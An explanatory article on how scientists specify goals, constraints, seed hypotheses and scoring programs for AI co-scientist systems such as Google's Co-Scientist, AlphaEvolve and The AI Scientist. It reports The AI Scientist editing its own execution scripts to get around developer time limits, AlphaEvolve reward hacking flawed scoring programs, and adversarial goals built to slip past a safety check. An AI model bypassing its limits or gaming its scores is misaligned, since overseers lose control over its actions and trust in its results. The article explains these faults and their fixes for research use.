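# How scientists specify goals and rank hypotheses in AI co-scientist systems

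## What an AI co-scientist system does and where the scientist comes in

An AI co-scientist system uses one or more language-model agents to generate and assess scientific hypotheses for a goal that a person sets. The scientist describes a problem, usually in ordinary language, and gets back a shortlist of hypotheses, a research proposal or a finished report. A hypothesis here is a proposed answer to a scientific question that an experiment or data analysis could support or undermine. An example is the hypothesis that a drug already sold to treat cancer also reduces liver scarring. The systems covered here date from 2024 or later, and most of the published trials come from biomedicine and machine learning.

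A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in response to the text it receives. An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and tools (such as web search, a database or a place to run code) that acts over several steps, using the output of one step in the next. In a multi-agent system, several agents pass text to one another. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for getting research ideas out of language models and groups them into five families, one of which is multi-agent systems. These systems imitate a scientific team, with specialised roles, criticism and debate.

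According to the same survey, the task is hard because a good idea must be both new and valuable (correct, plausible, feasible or useful). Seeking only novelty produces arbitrary ideas, while valuable ideas that aren't new are redundant. Methods that improve either novelty or value often reduce the other, so someone has to decide how to balance them, either the scientist openly or the developers through the software's default settings.

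### A run of Google's Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist is a convenient example to follow from start to finish. Google released a preprint about it in February 2025, and Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) published the peer-reviewed account, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, in *Nature* in May 2026. One of their test problems came from microbiologists who study capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, which are stretches of bacterial DNA that can build themselves a virus-like shell and move between cells. The microbiologists asked how these islands come to exist across different species of bacteria. Co-Scientist proposed that the islands interact with the tails of many different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and so widen their range of hosts. The microbiologists had already found this but had not yet published it.

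Seven kinds of agent turn a question like that one into an answer. The Supervisor agent parses the scientist's goal, breaks it into tasks and divides computing time among the others. The Generation agent searches the literature and writes the initial hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists. The Reflection agent checks each hypothesis for correctness, quality, novelty and safety, as a peer reviewer would. The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, so the system can drop duplicates and pair similar ideas for comparison. The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and computes a ranking from the wins and losses. The Evolution agent refines the top-ranked hypotheses and combines them into new ones. The Meta-review agent looks for patterns across all the reviews and debates, passes its findings back to the other agents, and writes the final research overview.

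These tasks do not run in a fixed order. The Supervisor keeps a queue, several agents work in parallel, and new hypotheses enter the ranking while old ones are still competing. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), most of the computation goes into verifying hypotheses against literature and data, and comparatively little into generating them. This verification depends on tools. In component tests, Gottweis and colleagues found that access to external search kept the Reflection agent from passing hypotheses that seemed novel but were implausible.

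All seven roles run on models from the Gemini family, so the "reviewer" differs from the "author" in its instructions, tools and the text it receives, and much less in what it knows. A human referee brings their own education and prejudices to a manuscript, but this system doesn't guarantee a comparable difference between its reviewer and author.

Gottweis and colleagues call the design "scientist-in-the-loop". The scientist can state preferences and constraints along with the goal, suggest hypotheses, refine the system's hypotheses, and comment by chat. After a run (one execution of the system on one goal, from input to final output), people still have to do the experiments.

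### Systems that propose and systems that also carry out the research

That last step separates two kinds of tool. Co-Scientist, as the *Nature* paper describes it, only proposes hypotheses and experimental protocols. Other systems also run the experiments and write the paper. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) contrasts Google's Co-Scientist, which it describes as a collaborator, with The AI Scientist, which it describes as an automated pipeline. The second version of The AI Scientist produced a manuscript that passed peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference.

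This difference affects who directs the research. If a tool only proposes ideas, a person has to read the shortlist and pick one before the research continues, because the experiment takes their money and months of their time. If the tool also runs the experiments, it picks which idea to pursue, and the scientist may not look at the results until the paper is finished. There is some reason to worry about leaving that choice to the tool, since *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) cites recent case studies in which autonomous research systems assessed novelty unreliably and showed poor research judgment.

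The boundary between the system's work and the scientist's shifted in August 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA co-chercheuse de Google DeepMind planifie désormais des expériences* (2026), summarising a report in The Decoder, described an extended Co-Scientist that plans experiments, operates laboratory equipment and writes papers. Google DeepMind says the system has worked in three disciplines, with uses that include synthesising new materials and developing an AI architecture for medicine without supervision. The name "Co-Scientist" now covers both this version and the earlier one, which made proposals, and the published evidence on how scientists work with it comes mainly from the earlier version.

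The other systems differ in what they ask of the scientist and in how far they carry the work.

| System | Maker | First described | The scientist supplies | The system returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | Sakana AI, University of Oxford, University of British Columbia | August 2024 | A research area in machine learning and starting code | A paper with code, experiments and an automated review |
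| Virtual Lab | Stanford University and Chan Zuckerberg Biohub | November 2024 | A research question and agendas for the agents' meetings | Designs for nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to test in the laboratory |
| Agent Laboratory | AMD and Johns Hopkins University | January 2025 | A research idea | Code and a research report |
| Co-Scientist | Google | February 2025 | A research goal in words, with preferences and constraints | Ranked hypotheses and a research overview |
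| The AI Scientist-v2 | Sakana AI and academic partners | April 2025 | A research topic in machine learning | A paper, after a branching search through possible experiments |
| Robin | FutureHouse | May 2025 | A disease to treat | Candidate drugs, then analysis of the laboratory data |
| AlphaEvolve | Google DeepMind | Mid-2025 | A starting program and code that scores solutions | An improved program |
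| Kosmos | Edison Scientific | November 2025 | An objective and a dataset | Reports on its findings |
| OpenScientist | Washington University in St. Louis and partners | March 2026 | A question, with data and documents if wanted | A report with findings and possible follow-up work |

Robin is between the two sorts of tool. According to laSexta's *Los asistentes de IA podrían acelerar el descubrimiento científico, según dos estudios*, some of its agents review literature and others analyse biological data. Robin suggested drugs for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and recommended the next analysis after experiments on retinal cells. The scientists do their work in the middle of this process, so they can disagree before the system continues.

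Kosmos leaves much less room for that. *Kosmos* (2025) describes runs of up to 12 hours in which the system alternates between analysing data, searching literature and generating hypotheses. It keeps a shared record so that its agents stay on the stated objective. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and covers 1,500 papers. That is too much for a scientist to read, so in practice they judge the run by its report and by spot checks of the work behind it.

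*AI co-mathematician* (2026) presents an interactive tool for mathematics research. The tool pursues several lines of work on a problem in parallel, and the mathematician redirects them as the research goes on.

### Which systems a scientist can use

OpenScientist is the easiest system to access. *OpenScientist* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) gives the address of a public website where researchers can submit a question and upload data, free of charge for as long as resources allow. The code is also available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so researchers can run the system on their own servers.

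Google opened Co-Scientist to individual researchers in May 2026 under the name Hypothesis Generation. Google DeepMind asked them to register their interest and promised a rollout over the following weeks. Engadget's *Google debuts AI-powered tools to optimize scientific research workflows* (2026) also described a gradual opening, through a form on the Google Labs website. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) reported that a companion tool, Computational Discovery, gives access on the same terms to AlphaEvolve and to a second Google system that writes and scores scientific code. A version of Co-Scientist for organisations was already in preview with Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US national laboratories. Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent* documents both Co-Scientist and AlphaEvolve for organisations.

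When *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) appeared in January, Kosmos was available only through Edison Scientific's commercial platform, and its code was not public. The AI Scientist-v2 is open source.

Whether the code is open affects how much of the system the scientist can change, as well as the price. In a closed system, the scientist can change only what the interface exposes. If the code is open, a laboratory with a competent programmer can also rewrite the agents' instructions or the rule the system uses to judge one hypothesis better than another. Roberts and colleagues make this a main argument for OpenScientist, though few clinicians will make such changes.

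### Where the scientist can act

A scientist can influence a run at six points: the goal, its clarification, the evaluation criteria, seed hypotheses, feedback, and the final choice of what to test. Few systems offer all six, and the same kind of input can take quite different forms.

Every system needs a goal. Co-Scientist takes a goal written in prose, Kosmos takes an objective and a dataset, and AlphaEvolve takes code that scores each candidate solution. A goal can greatly narrow the range of possible answers, as the microbiologists' question about bacterial DNA did. They had already identified a phenomenon that needed explaining and asked only about that. Co-Scientist then supplied the mechanism.

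Clarification means settling what the goal leaves open. As they learned to use OpenScientist, Roberts and colleagues ran it ten times on a study of blood tests for Alzheimer's disease in 325 people. In early runs, the system read empty cells in the data file as zeros, so people with no brain scan on record were counted as having a clear scan. It also took its threshold for a positive scan from the literature instead of using the study's own. The researchers dealt with both problems by adding the missing rules to their instructions, though a colleague on the study would have thought these rules too obvious to mention.

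Evaluation criteria are the qualities the system uses to judge hypotheses. Co-Scientist's defaults include plausibility, novelty, testability and safety, and the scientist can add desirable attributes or constraints, such as the experimental techniques available. A constraint limits the system only as far as the software enforces it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how The AI Scientist, whose experiments ran under hard-coded time limits, edited its own execution scripts and so got around restrictions its developers had set.

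A seed hypothesis is one that the scientist supplies for the system to rank, refine or combine with its own. Gottweis and colleagues asked seven biomedical experts for their best guesses on 15 difficult problems and had Co-Scientist refine them. The refined versions scored higher than the originals on the system's own rating method, a result the researchers call preliminary. These scores do not measure how much of an expert's original idea remains after refinement.

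Feedback is whatever the scientist tells the system after it has produced something. Co-Scientist accepts comments in chat. OpenScientist runs ten rounds by default, and Scripps AI Enablement's *OpenScientist* notes that people can step in between rounds. In any system that only proposes hypotheses, people make the final choice of which ones to test in the laboratory. Experts reviewed the candidates from Co-Scientist's cancer predictions before anyone tested them on cells.

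Steering here means giving an input that changes what the system investigates or recommends in the direction the scientist intended. A box where a scientist can type comments is not evidence that the comments have any effect. Steering is hard to demonstrate because language models tend to give different answers to the same request, so a shortlist that changed after feedback might have changed without it. A clean test would compare several runs of the same goal with the input to several runs without it. The ten Alzheimer's runs did not isolate the effect of input in this way, because the researchers revised their instructions and cleaned up their data as they went along. However, they could trace every error to a particular ambiguity in the instructions or an assumption about the data, so the clarifications probably caused the change in results.

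## Writing the research goal in words

The research goal is what the scientist asks the system to pursue, together with any constraints, preferences and background material. Co-Scientist accepts goals from a single sentence to a document tens of thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the scientist can attach hundreds of published papers. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) explains how the system processes this text, and the current version of the preprint also includes many of the agents' prompts and an outline of the code.

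Writing the goal takes little time. For a study of drugs against leukaemia, an expert clinician spent less than an hour on the initial prompt and about three hours reviewing the candidates at the end. The system does nearly all the work in between, so a careless phrase in the goal can affect every hypothesis on the shortlist.

### From the goal to the research plan configuration

After a goal passes an automated safety check, the Supervisor agent parses it into a research plan configuration, a structured list of preferences, constraints and evaluation criteria derived from the scientist's text. The configuration specifies, for example, whether the system should propose only novel hypotheses and whether it should consider experimental feasibility when judging them. The Supervisor saves the configuration in the agents' shared memory, then gives the Generation agent its first task.

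From then on, the software copies parts of the request into the agents' instructions. Each instruction is a template with blanks, which the software fills in before sending the text to the language model. The published templates show which agents get what:

| Agent and task | What it receives from the request | What the agent does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Generation: write a hypothesis from the literature | Goal, preferences, any existing hypothesis | Treats the preferences as the marks of a strong hypothesis |
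| Generation: simulate a debate between experts | Goal, preferences, desired attributes | Criticises each idea against the attributes |
| Reflection: check a hypothesis against a published article | Neither the goal nor the preferences | Judges whether the hypothesis explains the article's observations |
| Ranking: compare two hypotheses | Goal, preferences | Uses the preferences to pick the winner |
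| Evolution: make a hypothesis more feasible | Goal, preferences | Rewrites the hypothesis to meet the preferences |
| Meta-review: summarise the reviews | Goal, preferences | Reports recurring weaknesses for later proposals to avoid |

A scientist may mention a preference as a mild inclination, but the Ranking agent receives it as a criterion for deciding which of two hypotheses is superior. The templates don't attach weights to preferences, so a scientist who cares a great deal about cost and only slightly about speed has to say so in words and rely on the language model to balance the two.

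These templates have no separate blank for constraints. Constraints reach the agent as ordinary text in one of the other blanks, and the model has to identify and follow them.

The Reflection agent's published template, unlike the others, does not include the research goal, only an article and a hypothesis. In the outline of the code, the agent's main review covers novelty and correctness. A hypothesis could therefore get a good review without addressing the scientist's goal, and the Ranking agent would then have to rank it lower.

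In the same outline, a run ends when the system has produced a set number of ideas or compared each idea a set number of times. Neither limit depends on how well any hypothesis meets the goal. Gottweis and colleagues say that in the full system, the Supervisor also keeps statistics on progress towards the goal and uses them to decide when to stop.

### The five default criteria

Co-Scientist applies five default criteria to every goal:

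- Alignment: the output must match the goals, preferences and constraints that the scientist defined.
- Plausibility: the output must have no readily apparent flaws, and if it contradicts earlier literature it must state and justify the contradiction.
- Novelty: the output must propose something new that builds on earlier work, since other tools already summarise what is known.
- Testability: scientists must be able to check the output by experiment or observation, within the constraints they specified.
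- Safety: the output must not enable unsafe, unethical or harmful research.

The alignment and testability criteria depend on what the scientist writes in the research goal. If the goal doesn't mention equipment, budget or time, the testability criterion excludes very little, because some laboratory could test almost any biological hypothesis. The plausibility criterion allows a hypothesis to contradict the accepted view, as long as the contradiction is acknowledged and a reason is given.

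The default criteria include novelty but not importance. When Gottweis and colleagues later had experts rate the system's output, they asked about both novelty and impact, and a high impact score required the hypothesis to address a significant open question in the field. One of the ranking templates does mention usefulness, but a scientist who cares more about the importance of the question than the novelty of the answer should say so in the goal.

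### A worked example: the nuclear pore and ALS

The preprint illustrates the parsing step with a goal about amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease in which the nerve cells that control movement die. The goal concerns the nuclear pore complex, the channel through which molecules enter and leave a cell's nucleus. The proteins in this channel are called nucleoporins. Phosphorylation is the attachment of a phosphate group to a protein, which often changes how the protein behaves.

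In three sentences, the scientist asked for a novel hypothesis for the key factor or process that causes ALS and is related to phosphorylation of a nucleoporin. The request also included a detailed explanation of the mechanism and a feasible experiment to test the hypothesis. The system reduced this to one preference, two attributes and two constraints.

| The scientist's text | The parsed configuration |
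|---|---|
| A novel hypothesis | Novelty, three times: in the preference, as an attribute and as a constraint |
| A cause of ALS related to phosphorylation of a nucleoporin | No entry |
| A detailed explanation of the mechanism | A preference for a detailed explanation |
| A feasible experiment to test the hypothesis | The attribute "Feasibility", with no mention of an experiment |
| Nothing about correctness | The constraint "should be correct", which the system added |

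The missing subject matters less because the templates have a separate blank for the goal. An agent that receives the goal also receives the topic, which is ALS and the nuclear pore.

The change to "feasible" could matter more. The scientist wanted the answer to include one workable experiment. If feasibility is a general attribute, it can affect every comparison between hypotheses, so an idea that is easy to test may beat a better one that is harder to test but still within the laboratory's reach. The scientist didn't ask for that preference, though they might be happy with it.

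The added constraint requires hypotheses to be correct, but no agent can find out whether a new hypothesis about the cause of ALS is correct without an experiment. It can only estimate correctness from the literature and the model's own knowledge. The constraint therefore probably favours hypotheses close to what scientists already believe, while the novelty constraint does the opposite. The configuration doesn't specify which constraint should take priority.

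The same set of examples includes a hypothesis that the system wrote for a related ALS goal. That goal mentioned that the laboratory could use induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult cells reprogrammed so they can grow into other types. The proposed experiment uses motor neurons grown from the reprogrammed cells of patients and healthy people. In this case, a plain statement about resources was enough to get a suitable experiment.

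One criticism in the Reflection agent's review of the hypothesis was that its initial focus on two nucleoporins and two kinds of chemical modification could be too restrictive. The goal in the parsing example was narrower still, specifying one nucleoporin and one modification. A scientist who narrows a question on purpose should explain why in the goal, because the system may treat the narrowness as a fault. Gottweis and colleagues caution that the ALS material is illustrative and may contain errors, so it shows how the steps fit together but gives little evidence of how often they go wrong.

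### What a full goal contains

The goals in Google's main tests were much more complete than the ALS example. Seven biomedical experts, all with doctorates and working as postdoctoral researchers or faculty, wrote 15 goals on hard problems in their own fields. Each had the same format:

- a research title
- a clear set of goals
- preferences, naming the biological or disease areas of interest
- the attributes that a desirable solution would have
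- constraints on experimental techniques

These headings nearly match the fields of the research plan configuration, so the experts had already done most of the parsing by hand. Results on these 15 goals are therefore a poor guide to how well the system handles a one-sentence goal.

The public version of the tool interviews the scientist before the run to help write the goal. Google's help page for the tool, *How to research with Hypothesis Generation*, lists four elements of a goal. The research challenge defines the problem and what success would look like. Focus areas are the fields where the system should look for solutions. Preferences describe how the scientist wants the research done, including any constraints. The fourth element, a title, is optional.

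The help page also gives examples of research challenges that call for different kinds of answers: a mechanism of action, a design, an alternative strategy, an assessment of the best candidates to test, or a reason why something would fail. A goal such as "investigate protein X in liver disease" leaves the system to choose among these. The scientist might receive a list of possible mechanisms when they needed to know which of six existing compounds to test.

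The scientist can read the finished plan before starting the run and find the specifications again in the final report. Google offers a quicker standard run for testing and refining a goal, and a more thorough advanced run. A run may take several hours, so it makes sense to test the wording on a standard run first.

A goal can also include detailed professional guidance. For the leukaemia work, the preprint includes a several-page framework for assessing an existing drug. It covers patients' age and fitness, genetic risk groups, suitable cell lines, side effects, dosing and interactions with other medicines. Co-Scientist applied the framework to binimetinib, a cancer drug, and suggested it for older or frail patients whose leukaemia had returned or stopped responding to a standard treatment. It also noted that binimetinib avoids a common interaction with antifungal medicines.

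This case shows, as Gottweis and colleagues intended, that the system follows instructions. But the framework had already called interactions with antifungals a critical consideration for these patients. The system supplied the fact about binimetinib after the framework's writers had given the reason to look for it. A long goal can make the answer sound more expert partly because the goal already contains so much of an expert's knowledge.

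### Ways to narrow the search

The strictest way to restrict a search is for the scientist to give the system a closed list of possible answers, which the system then only ranks. In their work on finding new uses for existing drugs, Gottweis and colleagues had Co-Scientist consider 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, which makes 78,200 possible pairs, far too many for a person to read about. For such goals, the agents can consult specialised databases, for example to find every approved drug or every known cell receptor of a certain type. Google DeepMind lists ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, and UniProt, a database of proteins, among the resources it has connected.

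A restriction stated in words is weaker, as one of the preprint's examples shows. The glossary defines a repurposing candidate as an existing drug with an established safety profile, but the detailed sample of Co-Scientist's output proposes repurposing the compound KIRA6 for leukaemia. According to that output, KIRA6 is relatively new, has not gone through clinical trials and has limited safety data in humans. The Reflection agent noticed the lack of safety data and recommended testing the idea anyway.

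KIRA6 may still be worth testing, and a scientist looking for any promising compound would want to see it, but one who wrote "repurposing" in the hope of skipping years of safety studies would not. The word implied that the drug must already be approved, but the agents didn't enforce that requirement. A closed list of approved drugs would have excluded KIRA6. Without such a list, a scientist could at least ask explicitly for only those drugs that a regulator has approved for use in people.

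Co-Scientist can also index and search a private repository of publications and experimental data, so a laboratory can include its unpublished results. Alternatively, the scientist can name particular papers in the goal and ask the system to pursue a direction from them. The system then prioritizes methods of generating hypotheses that can read and combine those papers, though other material can still influence the hypotheses.

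Restricting what the system can read too far is risky, because an agent can't recognise an idea as old unless it finds the earlier work or already knows about it. Gottweis and colleagues gave the Reflection agent ideas from published papers, none of which should have counted as novel. The agent's average novelty score for them was 2.38 out of 10 with web search and 6.14 without it. This test compared search with no search, so it doesn't measure the effect of a small private library. Still, a scientist who confines the system to 30 papers should check separately that the resulting ideas haven't been published elsewhere.

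The scientist can also specify the form of the answer, such as the one-page statement of aims that the US National Institutes of Health requires in grant applications. Co-Scientist can use constrained decoding, which restricts the words the model can produce so that the text fits a template. The software can therefore enforce a proposal's layout more strictly than it can enforce most scientific requirements.

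### Seed hypotheses and the experts' best guesses

A scientist's seed hypothesis competes with the system's own in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. The Evolution agent adds new hypotheses without ever overwriting old ones, so the scientist's original wording stays in the tournament alongside any version derived from it.

In the outline of the code, though, the Evolution agent works on the five top-ranked hypotheses, so a seed that loses its early comparisons may not be developed, even if the scientist considers it the most interesting idea in the run. Someone who wants the system to work on one particular idea would do better to make that idea the subject of the goal.

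To test what the system can do with seeds, Gottweis and colleagues entered the experts' best guesses on the 15 goals, unchanged, in a tournament against the output of Co-Scientist and five other language models. They measured performance by Elo rating, a score from chess that rises when a hypothesis wins a comparison and falls when it loses. Co-Scientist's hypotheses received higher ratings than the experts' guesses.

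When Co-Scientist refined the guesses, their ratings at first rose about as fast as those of the hypotheses it generated alone, and later overtook them.

The rise over the original guesses is weak evidence of better science, since the judge was a language model in the same system that rewrote them. The Evolution agent fills gaps in the reasoning and elaborates on details, and the debate template lists sufficient detail and specificity among the things to consider when choosing a winner. An expert's guess could therefore gain points from a fuller write-up even if the underlying idea stayed the same. The researchers warn that the rating may favour attributes that don't match what scientists want.

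The comparison with Co-Scientist's unaided hypotheses is more informative. The system had worked on both sets, so a bias towards its own writing style should have affected them more equally. If the result holds up, an expert's starting idea adds something the system doesn't find by itself, at least as the system measures quality. That would be a good reason to supply a seed, but the comparison covered only 15 goals.

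No human judged whether the refined guesses were better. The experts did assess outputs for 11 of the 15 goals, but they compared Co-Scientist with three other models, and that comparison did not include the refined guesses. Other specialists in each field could test this with little effort by reading the original and refined versions without knowing which was which, ideally after someone had rewritten both to the same length.

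### Screening goals for danger

Co-Scientist runs an automated safety check on each goal before the agents receive it, and rejects those that seem potentially unsafe, such as a request for help making a pathogen more harmful. To test this check, Gottweis and colleagues used language models to write 1,200 adversarial goals across 40 topics, each designed to get dangerous or unethical research past the system. They also assembled slightly more than 2,000 safe goals to see whether the check would block legitimate work. They report that the system passed every test.

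The perfect score is encouraging, but it partly reflects how difficult the test was. Language models wrote the goals, and a determined specialist might disguise a request better or split it into several harmless-looking ones. The researchers call the analysis preliminary and have not released the goals publicly because they are sensitive, but offer to share them on request. Google DeepMind later commissioned independent evaluations of how people might misuse the system in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields, and used the findings to develop custom classifiers that flag unethical goals. Google's intended-use policy for these tools, last modified in April 2026, describes them as being for scientific researchers.

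After accepting a goal, the system also screens the hypotheses, because a safe goal can lead to an unsafe hypothesis. It removes potentially unsafe ones from the tournament and doesn't show them to the scientist. Someone studying how a virus escapes the immune system could therefore receive a shortlist that is missing relevant hypotheses, and the list wouldn't show that anything had been removed. However, the system logs its activities and the reasoning behind its safety decisions, so an auditor could find out what it removed.

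### What other systems ask for

A scientist gives Robin only the name of a disease, because the developers have already written most of the goal into the software. The scientist doesn't have to explain that they want a drug or what a useful answer would look like. Robin then selects which biological process to target and which drugs might affect it. A scientist with strong views on the mechanism has little room to express them in the request, and has to wait until the laboratory work to act on them.

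Kosmos takes a dataset along with its objective. The dataset narrows the work in a way that words can't, because the system can't test a claim about something nobody measured. The objective leaves open which variables to examine, which analyses to run and which of the many resulting leads to follow. The data also need explaining, and an objective for Kosmos could omit what an empty cell means, as the early instructions to OpenScientist did.

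In the Virtual Lab, an agent in the role of principal investigator leads a team of specialist agents. The researcher writes meeting agendas that divide one large goal, such as designing nanobodies against recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19, into smaller ones. The researcher can decide what the agents discuss at each stage and can write the next agenda after reading the results of the last meeting, but the agents choose how to answer each item. Writing agendas takes more of the researcher's attention than writing a single prompt, and it gives them more chances to change course.

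The first version of The AI Scientist needed starting code, which tied the research to an experimental set-up that a person had chosen. The AI Scientist-v2 gets only a description of a topic, so it has to find a specific problem within that topic, form a hypothesis and design the experiments. The person has chosen the area of research but may not have asked a question.

Co-Scientist's goals can be as brief as Robin's or far more detailed than any of these, so more depends on what the scientist writes. In all five systems, a language model has to interpret the goal and judge whether an answer satisfies it. AlphaEvolve users avoid much of that judgment by writing the goal as code that scores each answer.

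## Writing the goal as a scoring program

A scoring program is code that takes a candidate solution and returns a number. Suppose a mathematician wants the largest possible network with a certain property. The scoring program builds the network that a candidate describes, checks that it has the property, and returns its size. Anyone can then tell which of two candidates is better by comparing their scores.

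### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly until it scores well. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a division of labour in which a person defines what to achieve and the system works out how. The user supplies three things:

- a problem statement in ordinary language, which the software adds to the models' instructions
- an initial program, which can be crude as long as it runs, with markers around the parts that AlphaEvolve may rewrite
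- a scoring program, which returns one or more numbers and which AlphaEvolve can't edit

The system then repeats the same steps, often thousands of times:

1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A Gemini model proposes an edit, specifying which lines to replace and what to replace them with.
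4. The software applies the edit and runs the scoring program on the result.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score.

Programs with better scores are more likely to become parents. The database also keeps some variety, because a search that builds only on the best program so far can get stuck. To save time, the user can set tests of increasing difficulty, so that only programs that pass the easy tests go on to the harder, slower ones.

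In mathematics, the evolving program is often a search method, not a solution. AlphaEvolve gives each method a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, and scores the method by the solution it finds. Novikov and colleagues tested it on more than 50 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

The problem statement still affects the results, even though it doesn't change how the software calculates the score. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that experts in a problem's field always got much better results than other users. In one experiment, the researchers looked for small Nikodym sets, sets of points with a particular geometric property. AlphaEvolve did poorly until they told it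 that a smaller set was possible. It soon found much smaller sets without being told how to build them, and eventually came close to the best known size.

### Empirical Research Assistance

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) applies a similar method to data analysis and forecasting. It works only on what its developers call scorable tasks. Each task consists of a problem description, a scoring metric, and data for training and testing (Dorfman and Brenner, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered Empirical Research Assistance*, 2025). The scientist can also suggest methods to try or ideas from the literature.

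ERA keeps every program it has written in a tree, where each program branches from the one it modifies. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, give the rule for choosing which program to modify next. ERA picks the program *u* with the highest value of

rank score(*u*) + *c* × (1/*n*) × √*N* / (1 + *V*(*u*))

The rank score depends on where the program stands among all *n* programs in the tree. *V*(*u*) is the number of visits to the program, which goes up whenever ERA adds a program to the branch below it, and *N* is the total number of visits across the tree. The constant *c*, which the researchers set to 1, controls how much ERA favours programs with few visits. ERA builds on high-scoring programs first, but a program's priority falls as its branch grows, so the search eventually returns to older ideas.

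One of the test tasks was to combine measurements of single cells from different laboratories. The software has to remove differences caused by the laboratories' procedures while preserving real biological differences. A public benchmark scores such software on 13 metrics across six datasets and averages the results. How to average them depends on what matters to the scientist, and one who cares more about preserving rare biological differences than about removing every technical one might weight the metrics differently.

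A search that tries hundreds of programs can find one that happens to suit the data used for scoring. To guard against this, Aygün and colleagues ran the search on 20,000 cells from a separate dataset and used another 20,000 to choose between repeated searches. They then tested the winners on the benchmark's 1.7 million cells. Of 87 methods, 40 beat every published method on the leaderboard. The researchers also treated one existing method as a control instead of a competitor, because it used the cell-type labels from which the benchmark calculates its metrics.

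ERA's forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States had an average error score of 26, against 29 for the official combined forecast (lower is better). That comparison covered a past season and used data as of May 2025, so ERA had corrected figures that forecasters may not have had at the time. Later forecasts made during the season are better evidence, and Dorfman and Brenner (2026) report in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that these ranked at or near the top of public leaderboards for COVID-19, flu and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV).

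### The first AI Scientist's code template

In 2024, the first version of The AI Scientist started from a code template supplied by a person. The template limited the research by setting its starting point but, unlike AlphaEvolve's scoring program, didn't define success. The system still chose its own ideas, and an automated reviewer judged the finished paper.

Its successors dropped this restriction. Yamada, Lange and Hu (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, call their version "template-free", and *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a system that writes its experiment code from scratch. The system runs experiments in stages, starting each stage from the best-performing code of the previous one. Removing the template let the system attempt a wider range of experiments but also took away the most concrete limit a person had set on them.

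### When the score rewards the wrong thing

A scoring program can have errors like any other code, and a search that runs thousands of candidates through it is likely to find them. Reward hacking means getting a high score without making progress towards the intended goal. Georgiev and colleagues describe a clear case from the first problem they tried with AlphaEvolve.

They wanted a function *f* that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. For a function that is never negative, the score is

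the smallest value, for shifts *t* between 0 and 1, of ∫ *f*(*x*) *f*(*x* + *t*) d*x* / (∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*)²

The top of the fraction measures the overlap between the function and its shifted copy. The bottom stops a function from scoring higher just by being larger. Because the score uses the worst shift, a high-scoring function has to overlap well with its copy at every shift from 0 to 1. Mathematicians had already found a function that scores about 0.37 and proved that none can score more than 0.411.

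A computer usually has to approximate an integral from values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the approximation to get an impossibly high score.

A simpler, invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the scoring program tests only the shifts 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A candidate function consists of 20 narrow spikes, each 1 high and 0.01 wide, spaced 0.1 apart. Its total area is 0.2, which gives 0.04 when squared. At a shift of 1, ten spikes line up with ten others and the overlap is 0.1. The smaller shifts on the list give more overlap, so the program returns a score of 0.1 / 0.04, or 2.5. But at a shift of 0.05, every spike falls in a gap, so the overlap is zero and the function's true score is 0.

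The fault is easy to see in the output because the score of 2.5 is six times the proven maximum, and a graph of the function shows a row of spikes that match the program's list of shifts. If the maximum were unknown, the score alone might have looked like a discovery. Rescoring the winner with a finer set of shifts would also expose the fault.

The fix is to allow only step functions, which are flat except for jumps at regular intervals. The integrals then become sums that the computer can calculate exactly. The overlap changes linearly between multiples of the step width, so the worst shift must be at one of those multiples. With steps 0.01 wide, the program needs to check only 101 shifts. One of them is 0.05, so the comb now scores 0. Georgiev and colleagues say they would use bounded step functions if they tried their problem again. They haven't reported a new run, but this approach improved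 the known bounds on several related problems.

Other faults are harder to anticipate. One mathematician found that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. Protecting the scoring program from edits didn't prevent this, because the candidate supplied the object being measured. Georgiev and colleagues also mention scoring programs that depended on unreliable answers from a cheap language model.

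A score can also be correct but give the search too little guidance. In the kissing number problem, the goal is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. If a program returned 1 for a valid arrangement and 0 for anything else, a near miss and a hopeless attempt would both score 0. Georgiev and colleagues instead fixed the number of spheres and added up how far each pair overlapped, so the search could reduce the total gradually. Because of rounding errors, the total might never reach exactly zero, so they used a mathematical argument to turn a near-perfect arrangement into an exact one. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known number from 592 to 593.

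### How mathematicians revised their goals

These faults suggest that a scientist will rarely write the right scoring program on the first attempt. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied how people deal with this, recruiting 11 faculty members and senior researchers in mathematics from universities in the United States and Europe. Some rarely wrote code, while others were proficient programmers. Over three months, the participants created more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments on problems of their own choosing, an average of roughly 200 each.

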